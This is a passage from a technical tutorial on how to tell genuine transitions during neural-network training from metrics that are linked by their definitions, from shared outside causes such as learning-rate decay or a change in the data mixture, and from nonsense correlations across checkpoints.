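The tightest links come from metrics that require a whole sequence to be correct. Exact match, for example, scores an answer 1 if every token (a word or piece of a word) is right and 0 otherwise. If each of 20 tokens is independently right with probability 0.90, the probability of an exact match is $0.90^{20} \approx 0.12$. Raising the per-token accuracy to 0.95 roughly triples that probability, to 0.36.

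In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this effect to explain many reports of emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If the probability of a correct token is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss per token, then exact match over $k$ tokens is approximately

$$\left(e^{-L}\right)^k = e^{-kL}$$

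Under this approximation, exact match contains no information beyond what is in the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens aren't independent, but the formula still gives curves much like the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score of 1 or 0. They compared models of different sizes, but the same formulas apply to successive checkpoints of one run.

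Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports checkpoints' results on two multiple-choice exams, measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence against the rival explanation that all-or-nothing scoring created the jump. But the three results aren't independent confirmations of a structural change, because all three metrics are computed from the same probabilities. For a question with two options, for example, the Brier score is $2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct option.

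*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

### Word counts that have to mirror each other

Hong and Hong presented their word statistics partly as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, since none of the statistics uses a pass/fail threshold. The statistics shifted while the loss stayed smooth, so these metrics can jump without a jump in the loss.

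The average length of correctly written words can rise without a structural change. The network writes letter by letter, so it has to get every letter of a word right. If the probability of a correct letter rises gradually from 0.6 to 0.9, a one-letter word becomes 1.5 times as likely to come out right, and a four-letter word about five times. This raises the average length of the correct words. Hong and Hong observed a rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. Gradual improvement is a specific rival explanation to test, though this calculation doesn't show that it caused the rise.

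Some of their other metrics have a much tighter link. Hong and Hong cut the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. From these counts they computed the index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. A Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at random, has an index of 1. They also computed the KL divergence between the counts and a Poisson distribution with the same mean. (This isn't an output divergence, because it doesn't compare two checkpoints.)

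During training, the index fell from near 1 to a much lower value for correct words and did the reverse for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpreted this as correct words settling into a regular pattern and errors becoming random. They argued that the index and the KL divergence reinforce each other because they are not "mathematically redundant".

But every word is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts in a window must add up to 21. They therefore have exactly the same variance. Now suppose that the text has no pattern at all, and each word is correct with probability $s$, independently of the others. The variance is $21s(1-s)$, so the index is $1-s$ for correct words and $s$ for incorrect ones. The KL divergences also depend only on $s$:

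| Share of correct words | Index, correct | Index, incorrect | KL from Poisson, correct | KL from Poisson, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The whole flip appears in words drawn at random, only because more of them are correct. All four columns can be calculated from the share of correct words, so their agreement adds no information to a plot of that share.

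This explanation doesn't fit epochs 230 to 250, when the index for correct words briefly returned to about 1 while their KL divergence peaked. In the table, an index near 1 goes with a KL divergence near zero. Correct words may have come in clusters during those epochs. Any separate evidence of a reorganisation in these metrics is more likely to be in this brief departure than in the flip.

### Probes on the last layer

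Some researchers train a probe to predict the next word from the activations of the network's final layer. The model predicts the next word from the same activations, by multiplying them by a matrix and converting the resulting logits into probabilities. If the probe has the same form, the model's own matrix is one of the possible probes, so the best possible probe can't have a higher loss than the model on the same text. If the model's loss drops from 4 to 2.5, the best probe's loss is at most 2.5 afterwards.

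This bound doesn't cover every trained probe, and one trained on only a few thousand words of text may well do worse than the model. The link doesn't work in reverse either. The activations may contain what is needed for a good prediction before the model's output matrix uses it, in which case the probe improves first. The gap between the two losses is therefore more informative than the probe's loss alone.

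A probe that predicts whether the current word is a noun or a verb has no such bound, since the model's next-word probabilities don't specify that label. The attention score isn't linked to the loss by definition either, because a head's attention weights can change completely without affecting the outputs if later layers multiply its contribution by zero. Of the four metrics that jumped in the opening example, only the loss and the output divergence are linked by their formulas.

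### Statistics of the weights

For $n$ weights with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the length $R$ of the list of weights, also called the L2 norm, satisfies

$$R^2 = n(m^2 + v)$$

The weights 1, 1, 3 and 3 have mean 2 and variance 1, so their norm $R$ satisfies $R^2 = 4 \times (4 + 1) = 20$. Because the mean and variance determine the norm, the three metrics contain only two independent numbers. If the mean stays near zero, as it often does in a weight matrix, the norm and the variance give essentially the same curve.

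A similar relation holds for singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input along each of several perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to $R^2$, so their mean and variance also determine the norm. In a network with a single weight matrix, relations like these would determine four of the 14 metrics of Hu and colleagues from the other ten. The relations are no longer exact when the metrics are averaged over several matrices.

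Researchers also use singular values to estimate the rank of a set of activations, meaning how many directions the activations really occupy. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, calculate several such estimates from one list of singular values. One is the number of singular values above a small cutoff. Another is the number needed to reach 90% of the sum of squares. A third is the effective rank. If the squared singular values are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, it is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

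$$\text{effective rank} = \frac{(a_1 + a_2 + \dots)^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots}$$

Suppose the squared singular values are 4, 4, 1 and 1. The effective rank is 2.9, and three directions are needed to reach 90% of the total. If one of the two largest singular values doubles, its square becomes 16, the effective rank falls to 1.8, and two directions are enough. Changing one singular value has changed both metrics, but the number of singular values above a small cutoff is still four.

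Disagreement between such metrics can help locate a change in the network. In the image classifiers that Truong and Phan trained, the last phase of training mainly shrank the small singular values and left the dominant ones in place. A count of the singular values above a low cutoff can detect this change, but the effective rank hardly responds to it. Both metrics are computed from the same singular values, so a researcher shouldn't count them as separate confirmations.

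### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights give the same outputs. The coefficient is lower if there are more ways to change the weights near a checkpoint without changing the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it as

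$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left[\,\text{average loss at nearby weights} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples. The method draws the nearby weights at random, favouring those with a low loss and those close to the checkpoint, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours a low loss.

The formula subtracts the loss at the checkpoint. Suppose $n\beta$ is 100, the checkpoint's loss is 3.00 and the nearby average is 3.10, which gives an estimate of 10. If the checkpoint's loss falls to 2.95 and the nearby average doesn't change, the estimate rises to 15. If both fall by 0.05, it stays at 10. A chance error in the checkpoint's loss also directly changes the estimate. If the published loss curve uses the same text, the error shifts both that curve and the estimate, so it is better to use separate text for each.

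At a true minimum, the height of the loss doesn't affect the estimate. If the minimum is bowl-shaped, each steep direction adds about one half to the estimate and each flat direction adds about zero. But Wang and colleagues warn that the estimator relies on the checkpoint being at a minimum, which is unlikely during training.

This can create a link to the gradient norm. On a slope, the random draws drift downhill towards lower losses, which makes the estimate too low. If the loss near the checkpoint is a straight slope with gradient norm $g$, the estimate becomes

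$$\hat{\lambda} = -\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength with which the method keeps the draws close to the checkpoint. The true coefficient is always positive. Real losses also curve, so the effect will usually be smaller, but a steep fall in the loss can by itself produce a dip in the estimated coefficient.

The coefficient can still contain information that the loss doesn't. When Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for each attention head in a two-layer network, heads with different functions followed different curves. The loss is a single number for the whole network, so it can't distinguish between heads. Wang and colleagues also think the estimates probably rank the heads correctly even if the values are inaccurate.

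### Testing for links that algebra misses

Some links are hard to spot, especially when a metric is computed by several hundred lines of code. Another way to find them is to compute the metrics on artificial inputs that don't come from learning and check whether they still vary together.

Random logits are enough to find links between metrics that need only the network's outputs. Suppose each question has two options, and the difference between the correct and incorrect logits is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we generate many sets of these questions and calculate the average loss and accuracy of each set, the correlation between the two metrics across sets is −0.77. No network was involved, so this correlation comes entirely from the formulas and the chosen distribution. The logits should cover the range that occurs in the real run, because some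 links only matter in part of it. For example, the bound on the error rate has no effect at high losses.

Arnold and colleagues made a similar check on a different transition. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes generated text more or less random, and found sharp changes in a model's output at certain temperatures. One of these changes also occurred in a very basic model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency, so it can occur without anything the large model had learned about how words fit together. The table of randomly drawn words provides the same kind of check for Hong and Hong's metrics.

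Metrics that use activations or weights require a real network. The researcher can take a checkpoint, add a small random change to all its weights, and recalculate every metric, then repeat this a few hundred times from the same checkpoint. The random changes should all be the same size. If the sizes vary, the larger changes will damage the whole network, and the loss, probe accuracy and attention score will get worse together even if their formulas have nothing in common.

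If two metrics move together in this test, the next step is to repeat it on an untrained network. A correlation that also appears there probably comes from the metrics' formulas or the network's architecture. If it appears only in the trained network, it isn't definitional, because it depends on something the network has learned, such as a head whose output now affects many predictions.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because random changes rarely resemble the changes that training makes. The test would probably miss the link between the gradient norm and the fall in loss, because that link depends on the weights moving along the gradient, and a random change to millions of weights is almost perpendicular to the gradient. To catch such links, the researcher can also move the weights slightly along the updates that training made.

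## Listing outside causes that move every metric

Metrics with unrelated formulas can still jump together if something else changes at the same step, such as the learning rate, the training text or how the researcher evaluates checkpoints. Most of these causes leave a recognisable sign in the curves or the training log, and a researcher can often check for them without training another network from scratch.

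### Learning-rate warm-up and decay

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually raise it from near zero at the start (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay). A warmup–stable–decay schedule keeps it constant in between, so the decay begins abruptly. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss improves much faster as soon as the decay starts. It repeats an explanation that compares the loss to a valley with a river at the bottom. Large steps keep the network bouncing between the valley's sides while it drifts downstream, and smaller steps let it sink to the river.

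A single weight with the bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ is enough to show the effect. If each gradient contains random noise with variance $s^2$, the weight jitters around the bottom of the bowl. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the jitter raises the average loss by about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes 90% of the excess loss caused by the weights jittering around the minimum, although the minimum itself hasn't moved. If the same jitter also added noise to the activations and attention weights, the probe accuracy and attention score will improve at the same time.

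The clearest sign that learning rate decay is the cause is a jump that begins exactly when the learning rate starts to fall. The direction of the change in output divergence is another sign. Neighbouring checkpoints should become more alike as the jitter shrinks, and *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports that weight updates are much larger before the decay than during it. Decay therefore explains a fall in output divergence more easily than the sharp rise in the opening example. This isn't conclusive, because a real network's outputs could also shift in a consistent direction as the jitter disappears.

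One check that takes little compute is to average the weights of several checkpoints from just before the learning-rate decay. In the one-weight model, averaging ten checkpoints with independent jitter removes 90% of the excess loss, as much as cutting the learning rate tenfold. If the averaged network already has the better loss, probe accuracy and attention score, the network had learned what produces them before the decay, and the decay only reduced the jitter that hid it.

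Learning rate decay doesn't move every metric. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares runs whose learning rate falls to zero with runs that stop at a higher rate. The runs that reached zero had a lower loss. One measure of similarity within the network's output matrix followed the loss, but a second property of that matrix and the similarity between activations showed no consistent trend. Metrics that don't respond to decay are useful to plot with the others, because a jump in one of them counts against decay as the explanation.

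Metrics of the loss's curvature probably respond to the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the maximum curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stay near that value, so halving the learning rate doubles it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that learning rate decay increases this curvature in language models, and that models with higher curvature lose more of their general abilities in fine-tuning. They acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that language models follow the pattern of plain gradient descent.

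Warm-up can bring jumps in different metrics closer together. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) measures when a model learns which tokens are possible in a context and when it learns which one is most frequent. Adding a warm-up of 384 steps delayed the first transition to 186.8 million tokens, only 4.9 million before the second. The model still learned to rank pairs of tokens by frequency much later, at 255.6 million. This result comes from a single seed, but van der Wal and colleagues also found that representations shifted most at the end of warm-up.

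Since warm-up comes early, repeating that part of training with a different warm-up length takes fairly little compute. If the jumps move with the end of warm-up, the schedule at least determines their timing. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar test of a point early in training where the loss starts to improve much more slowly. This slowdown appeared again, with similar fits, under a schedule with gradual decay.

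### Shifts in the data mixture

A new mixture of training text can lower the training loss before the network has learned anything from it. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 nat per word on code and 3 nats on prose. If the share of code rises from 20% to 50%, the average training loss falls from 2.6 to 2.0 at the next step. Using longer stretches of text has a similar effect, because words with more context before them are easier to predict.

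An immediate drop in the training loss, with no drop in the loss on fixed held-out text, is the sign of a change in the data mixture. Later, as the network adapts, the held-out metrics can move too, mostly on text that resembles the new mixture. Researchers can check for this cause by computing each metric separately for each kind of text, such as code or prose, using the same text and context length at checkpoints before and after the change. If the metrics improved only on the kinds of text whose share rose, the mixture is the likely cause.

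Engineers often change the data mixture and the learning rate at the same time. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, notes that the training loss dropped at the start of decay, when the learning rate, the data mixture and the context length all changed, so the loss curve can't show how much each contributed.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports the same problem in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop, Wilam tracked the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. On a branch of the run where the learning rate decayed, the turnover in these sets slowed for all 169 elements. Wilam doesn't credit the slowdown to the learning rate, because the data mixture changed at the start of the same branch. Either change could have affected all the elements at once, so their agreement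 doesn't show which one was responsible.

Branches can also separate the two causes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes runs in which engineers copied a checkpoint and lowered the learning rate only on the copy, while the main run continued at a constant rate. A researcher can use the main run as a control, because a shift that appears only on the branch must come from something that differs there. It would also help to train two short branches from the last checkpoint before the change, one with the old text and a falling learning rate, and the other with the new text and a constant learning rate.

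### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, show how badly this can mislead. They wanted a metric of rich training, in which a network changes its internal features instead of reusing its initial ones. In one experiment, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits for 200 epochs, with strong weight decay and a learning rate so low that the network learned almost nothing.

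For each richness metric in the table, a lower value is supposed to mean richer training:

| Metric | Start | After 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Similarity of the features to the initial ones | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 3,100 | 0.000022 |
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| New measure of Nam and colleagues | 0.59 | 1.0 |

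With ten digits, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The three older metrics still fell as if the network had transformed its features. The typical weight had shrunk by a factor of about 12,000, which directly explains the fall in the norm. The similarity metric measures how far the features have moved but not in what way, so shrinkage affects it as much as learning does.

The class-spread metric fell because Nam and colleagues added 0.0001 to the spread between classes to keep the division stable. If this constant dominates the denominator, the metric is the spread within classes multiplied by 10,000. The spread within classes ended at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, and this product is almost exactly the final value in the table, so the metric had become a measure of the size of the activations.

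The new measure compares the activations before the last layer with the outputs after it, and it correctly moved towards the poor end of its scale. It can also respond to real learning, falling from 0.51 to 0.11 when a small transformer went from memorising answers to generalising on modular division. But in the weight-decay experiment all four richness metrics changed a lot, so a researcher who only checked whether they moved together would have wrongly counted each change as a confirmation.

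If the weight norm falls steadily while accuracy stays flat, shrinking weights may have caused a jump in the metrics. To check, the researcher can take the checkpoint from before the jump, shrink its weights to their later norms, and recalculate the metrics. If this reproduces the jump, the smaller norms can explain it without the network having learned anything.

In ordinary training, weight decay also affects the loss through the size of the weights. A step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one, so its effect depends on the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, compared runs that had different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio between them. The gap between loss curves,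 averaged over training, had a median of 0.0025 nats across 26 comparisons. Changing only the seed in one of these set-ups produced a gap of 0.011 to 0.016 nats.

They then compared a run with weight decay to one without it. The two loss curves differed considerably, but adjusting the second run's learning rate to match the first run's effective rate reduced the average difference to 0.0048. The curves matched less closely when the learning rate and the norm changed quickly, and in networks without certain normalisation steps.

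The effective learning rate can therefore change even when the logged learning rate is constant. In the one layer of OpenCoder that Wilam measured, the norms of three weight matrices grew by 81% to 89% over training at a constant learning rate, which lowers the effective rate by 45% to 47%. This growth was spread over two trillion tokens, so it couldn't cause a sudden jump, but a change in the weight-decay setting might. Plotting the learning rate divided by the norm takes a few minutes and would show both gradual and sudden changes in the effective rate.

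### Loss spikes and numerical precision

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, usually followed by a recovery. One cause is overshooting. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight $w$ by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 2.2, the weight changes sign and grows by 20% in magnitude at every step, so the loss grows about 38-fold in ten steps. In a real network, the curvature changes during training, and training often settles again.

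If a researcher saves a checkpoint during a loss spike, all the metrics will probably be worse there, and the recovery by the next checkpoint will look like a simultaneous improvement. The training log normally has a loss for every step, so the researcher can easily find the spike and compare the later checkpoint with the last one before it. Some damage can last, as the two outlier runs of van der Wal and colleagues suggest.

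Numerical precision can affect every metric because computers round the numbers in a network, often to 16 bits. In the common bf16 format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding can move a logit of 20 by up to about 0.06, which changes the odds between two words by about 6%. If someone switches the number format, software or hardware in the middle of an evaluation, all the metrics can shift at that checkpoint. Recalculating the metrics in 32 bits on both sides of the shift will show whether rounding caused it.

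Rounding during training is harder to detect. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so an update of 0.003 to a weight of 1.5 disappears when the computer rounds to the nearest number. Many runs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. In a run without one, lowering the learning rate can freeze many weights at once. A researcher can check for this by counting the weights that are identical in two successive checkpoints.

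### Evaluation on shared examples

The measurement procedure is also a shared cause. When two metrics are computed on the same sample of sentences, their sampling errors have the same correlation as their scores on individual sentences, whatever the sample size. Suppose sentences with a high loss also tend to have wrong probe predictions, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The sampling errors then have a correlation of 0.6 with either 100 or 100,000 sentences, although the errors are smaller with the larger sample.

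Computing each metric on different sentences removes this correlation, but splitting a fixed set at random into two halves increases the sampling error in each metric. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 independent questions and 1.8 points on 500. If two jumps coincide on the full set but not on separate halves, shared sampling error is a plausible reason, provided the jumps are still large enough to see on the smaller samples.

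Splitting the test sentences into separate halves doesn't remove random movement of the network itself. Both halves use the same weights, so a brief disturbance of the weights can affect several metrics at once. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this movement on 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights, accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. On some other benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the sampling error was low but the scores still moved a lot between checkpoints.

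A jump is credible only if it is larger than the scatter of the scores over a quiet stretch of training. A one-point rise on those science questions would be unremarkable. Heineman and colleagues found that, across benchmarks, this scatter also predicts the variation between seeds well, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 when the seed changes the initial weights and 0.86 when it changes the data order. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise. When they used small models to predict which of two training corpora would be better for a larger model, averaging checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the mean score of all 30 benchmarks.

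### Smoothing and coarse checkpoints

Averaging over checkpoints gives a more reliable estimate of a jump's size but a less reliable estimate of its timing. A moving average over ten checkpoints turns a sudden jump into a ramp ten checkpoints long. Two jumps three checkpoints apart become ramps that overlap for seven, and can easily look like one event on a plot. The formula that Chen and colleagues use to find a break has a similar limitation. For a perfectly sudden jump, it reaches the same maximum at $\Delta$ neighbouring steps, so small fluctuations determine which of them counts as the break. Researchers should take the timing from the raw curves and keep $\Delta$ small.

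Widely spaced checkpoints can also make unrelated jumps look simultaneous. Suppose that eleven checkpoints divide a run into ten intervals, and that four metrics start to rise at unrelated times. If each onset is equally likely to fall in any interval, the probability that all four fall in the same one is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{1000}$$

But onsets are rarely spread so evenly, because networks learn much more in some parts of training than in others. If each onset has a 60% chance of falling in one particular busy interval, all four fall there with probability

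$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

The probability of the coincidence has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8, although the metrics are still independent. For instance, a sharp change in attention between two adjacent checkpoints of the language model OLMo could have happened at any step between them.

The remedy is to rerun the busy interval from the checkpoint before it, using the same data order and saving checkpoints more often. If the new checkpoints divide the interval into ten parts, and unrelated onsets are equally likely to fall in any part, the probability that all four fall in the same part is 0.13 × 0.001, or about 1 in 7,700.

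Wilam reports two cases in which events falsely appeared simultaneous. It compares each checkpoint with a later one to find when the neurons responding to each Python element stopped changing. Near the end of the run, the later checkpoint had to be closer, so the measured change was smaller, and twelve elements appeared to settle at the same point. On the branch with the falling learning rate, all 169 appeared to settle at the first checkpoint because nearly every value was already past the threshold when the branch began.

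Wilam corrected the rule by requiring agreement between two checkpoint spacings and a visible crossing of the threshold. Wilam then added artificial settling points to the measured curves. The new rule detected over 99% of the abrupt ones and reported none in curves without them. A researcher with four metrics can test a jump detector the same way, by adding artificial jumps at different steps and counting how often the detector reports them as simultaneous.

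### Weights that move along few directions

Even if the schedule, data and measurements are all in order, there is an internal reason to expect dependent metrics. Suppose that all the weights move along a single direction, and let $a$ be the distance they have moved. For small movements, two metrics $f$ and $g$ change by

$$\Delta f \approx c_f\,\Delta a, \qquad \Delta g \approx c_g\,\Delta a$$

where $c_f$ and $c_g$ are constants. The two changes are always proportional, even if the formulas for $f$ and $g$ have nothing in common. If the weights move along two directions, two metrics can vary separately, but the change in a third can usually be calculated from the first two.

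Brokman, Betser and Turjeman found evidence in *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model* (2023) that weights move in a coordinated way. They recorded each weight's value over training and grouped weights whose curves were strongly correlated. They then replaced each weight's curve with a scaled and shifted copy of one representative curve from its group. Ten groups or fewer were enough in most cases, and the simplified networks performed about as well as the originals. Weights from the same layer usually belonged to several groups, so one coordinated movement could affect metrics from many parts of the network.

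*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) links such movements to the network's outputs. It takes the differences between successive checkpoints and finds perpendicular directions, called modes, that can be combined to reproduce every difference. With 51 checkpoints of a small Pythia model, this gives 50 modes. Twenty of them reproduced the change in the model's logits on new text with an $R^2$ of 0.967. The modes with the most movement weren't always the most important. The five with the largest effect on the outputs reached an $R^2$ of 0.728, compared with 0.134 for the five with the most movement.

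Honarvar also blocked the leading modes during training, in small transformers learning to complete repeated patterns. Over five seeds, blocking the single leading mode reduced accuracy on new examples from 95.7% to 29.8% at step 7,000. Blocking modes with a similar amount of movement but less effect on the outputs left accuracy at 86% to 89%. The modes came from an earlier run with the same initial weights, so the test shows that these runs depended on those directions, but it doesn't show that runs from other seeds would use them.

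Movement in only a few directions doesn't have to mean one event, though. Part of the apparent simplicity comes from the recording, since 51 checkpoints can give at most 50 modes, however many directions the weights used. Analyses of the weights' positions can also mislead, because in a long random walk with very many dimensions, a single direction accounts for $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of the variance even though the steps are independent. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* finds that one direction accounts for most of the variance in each phase of training, which by itself is weak evidence of coordination. Honarvar largely avoids this problem by analysing the steps instead of the positions.

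A few modes can leave out movement that matters a great deal to a particular metric. The twenty Pythia modes closely matched the overall change in the logits, but the most probable next word computed from them never agreed with the real model's. With twice as many intervals between checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, agreement rose only to 64%. A model's accuracy can therefore depend on movements that barely affect the average change in its logits.

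Directions also give little information about timing. The weights could move along one mode early in training and along another much later. Even steady movement in a single direction can produce separate jumps in the metrics, for example if an attention head switches to the correct word 30% of the way along and the probe's predictions change at 70%. Plotting the movement along each mode over time, next to the metrics, helps distinguish these cases. If the metrics jump while the weights move steadily along every mode, the jumps come from thresholds in the network or in the metrics.

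## Measuring dependence across checkpoints and runs

After checking for definitional links and outside causes, a researcher still needs to measure how strongly the remaining metrics depend on each other. Correlation between their curves over a run's checkpoints is weak evidence of dependence, because almost any two such curves correlate as the network improves during training.

*Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gave this problem its name. Its best-known example compares the death rate in England and Wales with the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was 0.95.

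Suppose the probe accuracy and the attention score follow the same upward trend, which accounts for 90% of the variance of each, and the rest is independent noise. Their correlation is then 0.9, but knowing that the probe accuracy is above the trend at some checkpoint doesn't help predict whether the attention score is too.

Jumps don't have to coincide to produce a high correlation either. If one metric goes from 0 to 1 after a fraction $u$ of the checkpoints, and another does so after a later fraction $v$, their correlation is

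$$\sqrt{\frac{u(1-v)}{v(1-u)}}$$

If two metrics are flat except for one upward jump each, at 40% and 60% of the way through training, their Pearson correlation across checkpoints is 0.67. In a run with 154 checkpoints, the jumps are about 31 checkpoints apart.

Two independent series can appear related even when neither has a trend. Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Using a standard test, they found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, when the rate should have been 5%. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, calculated that the correlation between two long independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. For two unrelated series of 154 independent points, the standard deviation would be 0.08.

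Neuroscientists have the same problem, because the activity of neurons drifts slowly during a recording. According to The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, Guido Meijer made fun of the problem in 2021 by reporting that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials, and the usual significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 runs of the simulation.

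When Harris fitted a prediction to some randomly chosen trials and tested it on the held-out ones, the unrelated neurons still appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation. Holding out whole blocks of consecutive trials reduced the false positive rate to 54% for an on-off behaviour, but only to 92% for a continuous one. A researcher who predicts probe accuracy from the loss at some checkpoints and tests the prediction at others is likely to be misled in the same way.

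### How many independent checkpoints a run contains

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar values, so each new one adds less information than an independent measurement would. The statistician Maurice Bartlett derived a correction for this in 1935. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lag-one autocorrelations of two metrics, meaning the correlation of each metric with its own value one checkpoint earlier. If $n$ checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are worth about

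$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent points. With both autocorrelations at 0.95, $ab$ is 0.9025, and 154 checkpoints are worth about 8 points.

The formula assumes that each metric's autocorrelation falls geometrically, so that it is $a$ at one checkpoint's distance, $a^2$ at two and so on. Multiplying the autocorrelations of the two metrics and adding up the products in both directions gives

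$$1 + 2ab + 2(ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

If the two metrics are independent, this sum is the factor by which the variance of their correlation increases. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must have an absolute value above about 0.16 with 154 independent points, or about 0.71 with 8.

Saving checkpoints more often in the same run adds almost no independent information. Doubling the number of checkpoints raises the lag-one autocorrelation from 0.95 to about 0.975, and the 308 checkpoints are still equivalent to only about 8 independent points.

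Bartlett's correction also requires that the series have no trend and that their fluctuations behave the same way throughout training. Two trending curves with a correlation of 0.95 would pass even the higher threshold of 0.71, so the correction can't make a correlation between raw curves reliable. It is more useful after the researcher removes the trend.

### The common course of training

The networks of van der Wal and colleagues show how similar the curves of two unrelated networks can be. There are fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Only the last 143 are evenly spaced, and with autocorrelations of 0.95 they would be worth about 7 independent points.

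Van der Wal and colleagues calculated two metrics besides macro-F1 from the same probes. The codelength ratio measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, compared with a probe on the untrained network. The subspace angle compares the probes of two successive checkpoints, and a larger angle means the network's representation of the labels has changed more.

They then correlated each metric's curve between networks of different sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. These networks have no weights in common, so a change inside one can't have moved another's curve. They do share the training text, much of the training procedure and the general order in which language models learn. If curves from separate networks can correlate at 0.99, a correlation of 0.99 between two metrics of one network isn't evidence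 of anything specific to that network.

These figures are somewhat inflated because van der Wal and colleagues joined the curves of all seven labelling tasks before correlating them. If some tasks are easier than others for every network, those differences raise the correlation. The figures also compare each metric with itself, so they don't measure how strongly two different metrics depend on each other.

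The subspace angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed roughly level until step 10,000, and then fell to about 20 degrees. It roughly followed the learning rate, which peaked around step 2,000 and then declined. Part of the early rise may also come from the widening gaps between checkpoints. Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off near step 10,000, so all three metrics changed most in the same part of training. Large early changes in the representations came with better scores, but some of the smaller late changes came with worse ones.

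Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how closely networks trained with different seeds agreed on multiple-choice questions. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the early peak occurred because all the networks started by choosing the same wrong answers.

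### Correlating changes instead of values

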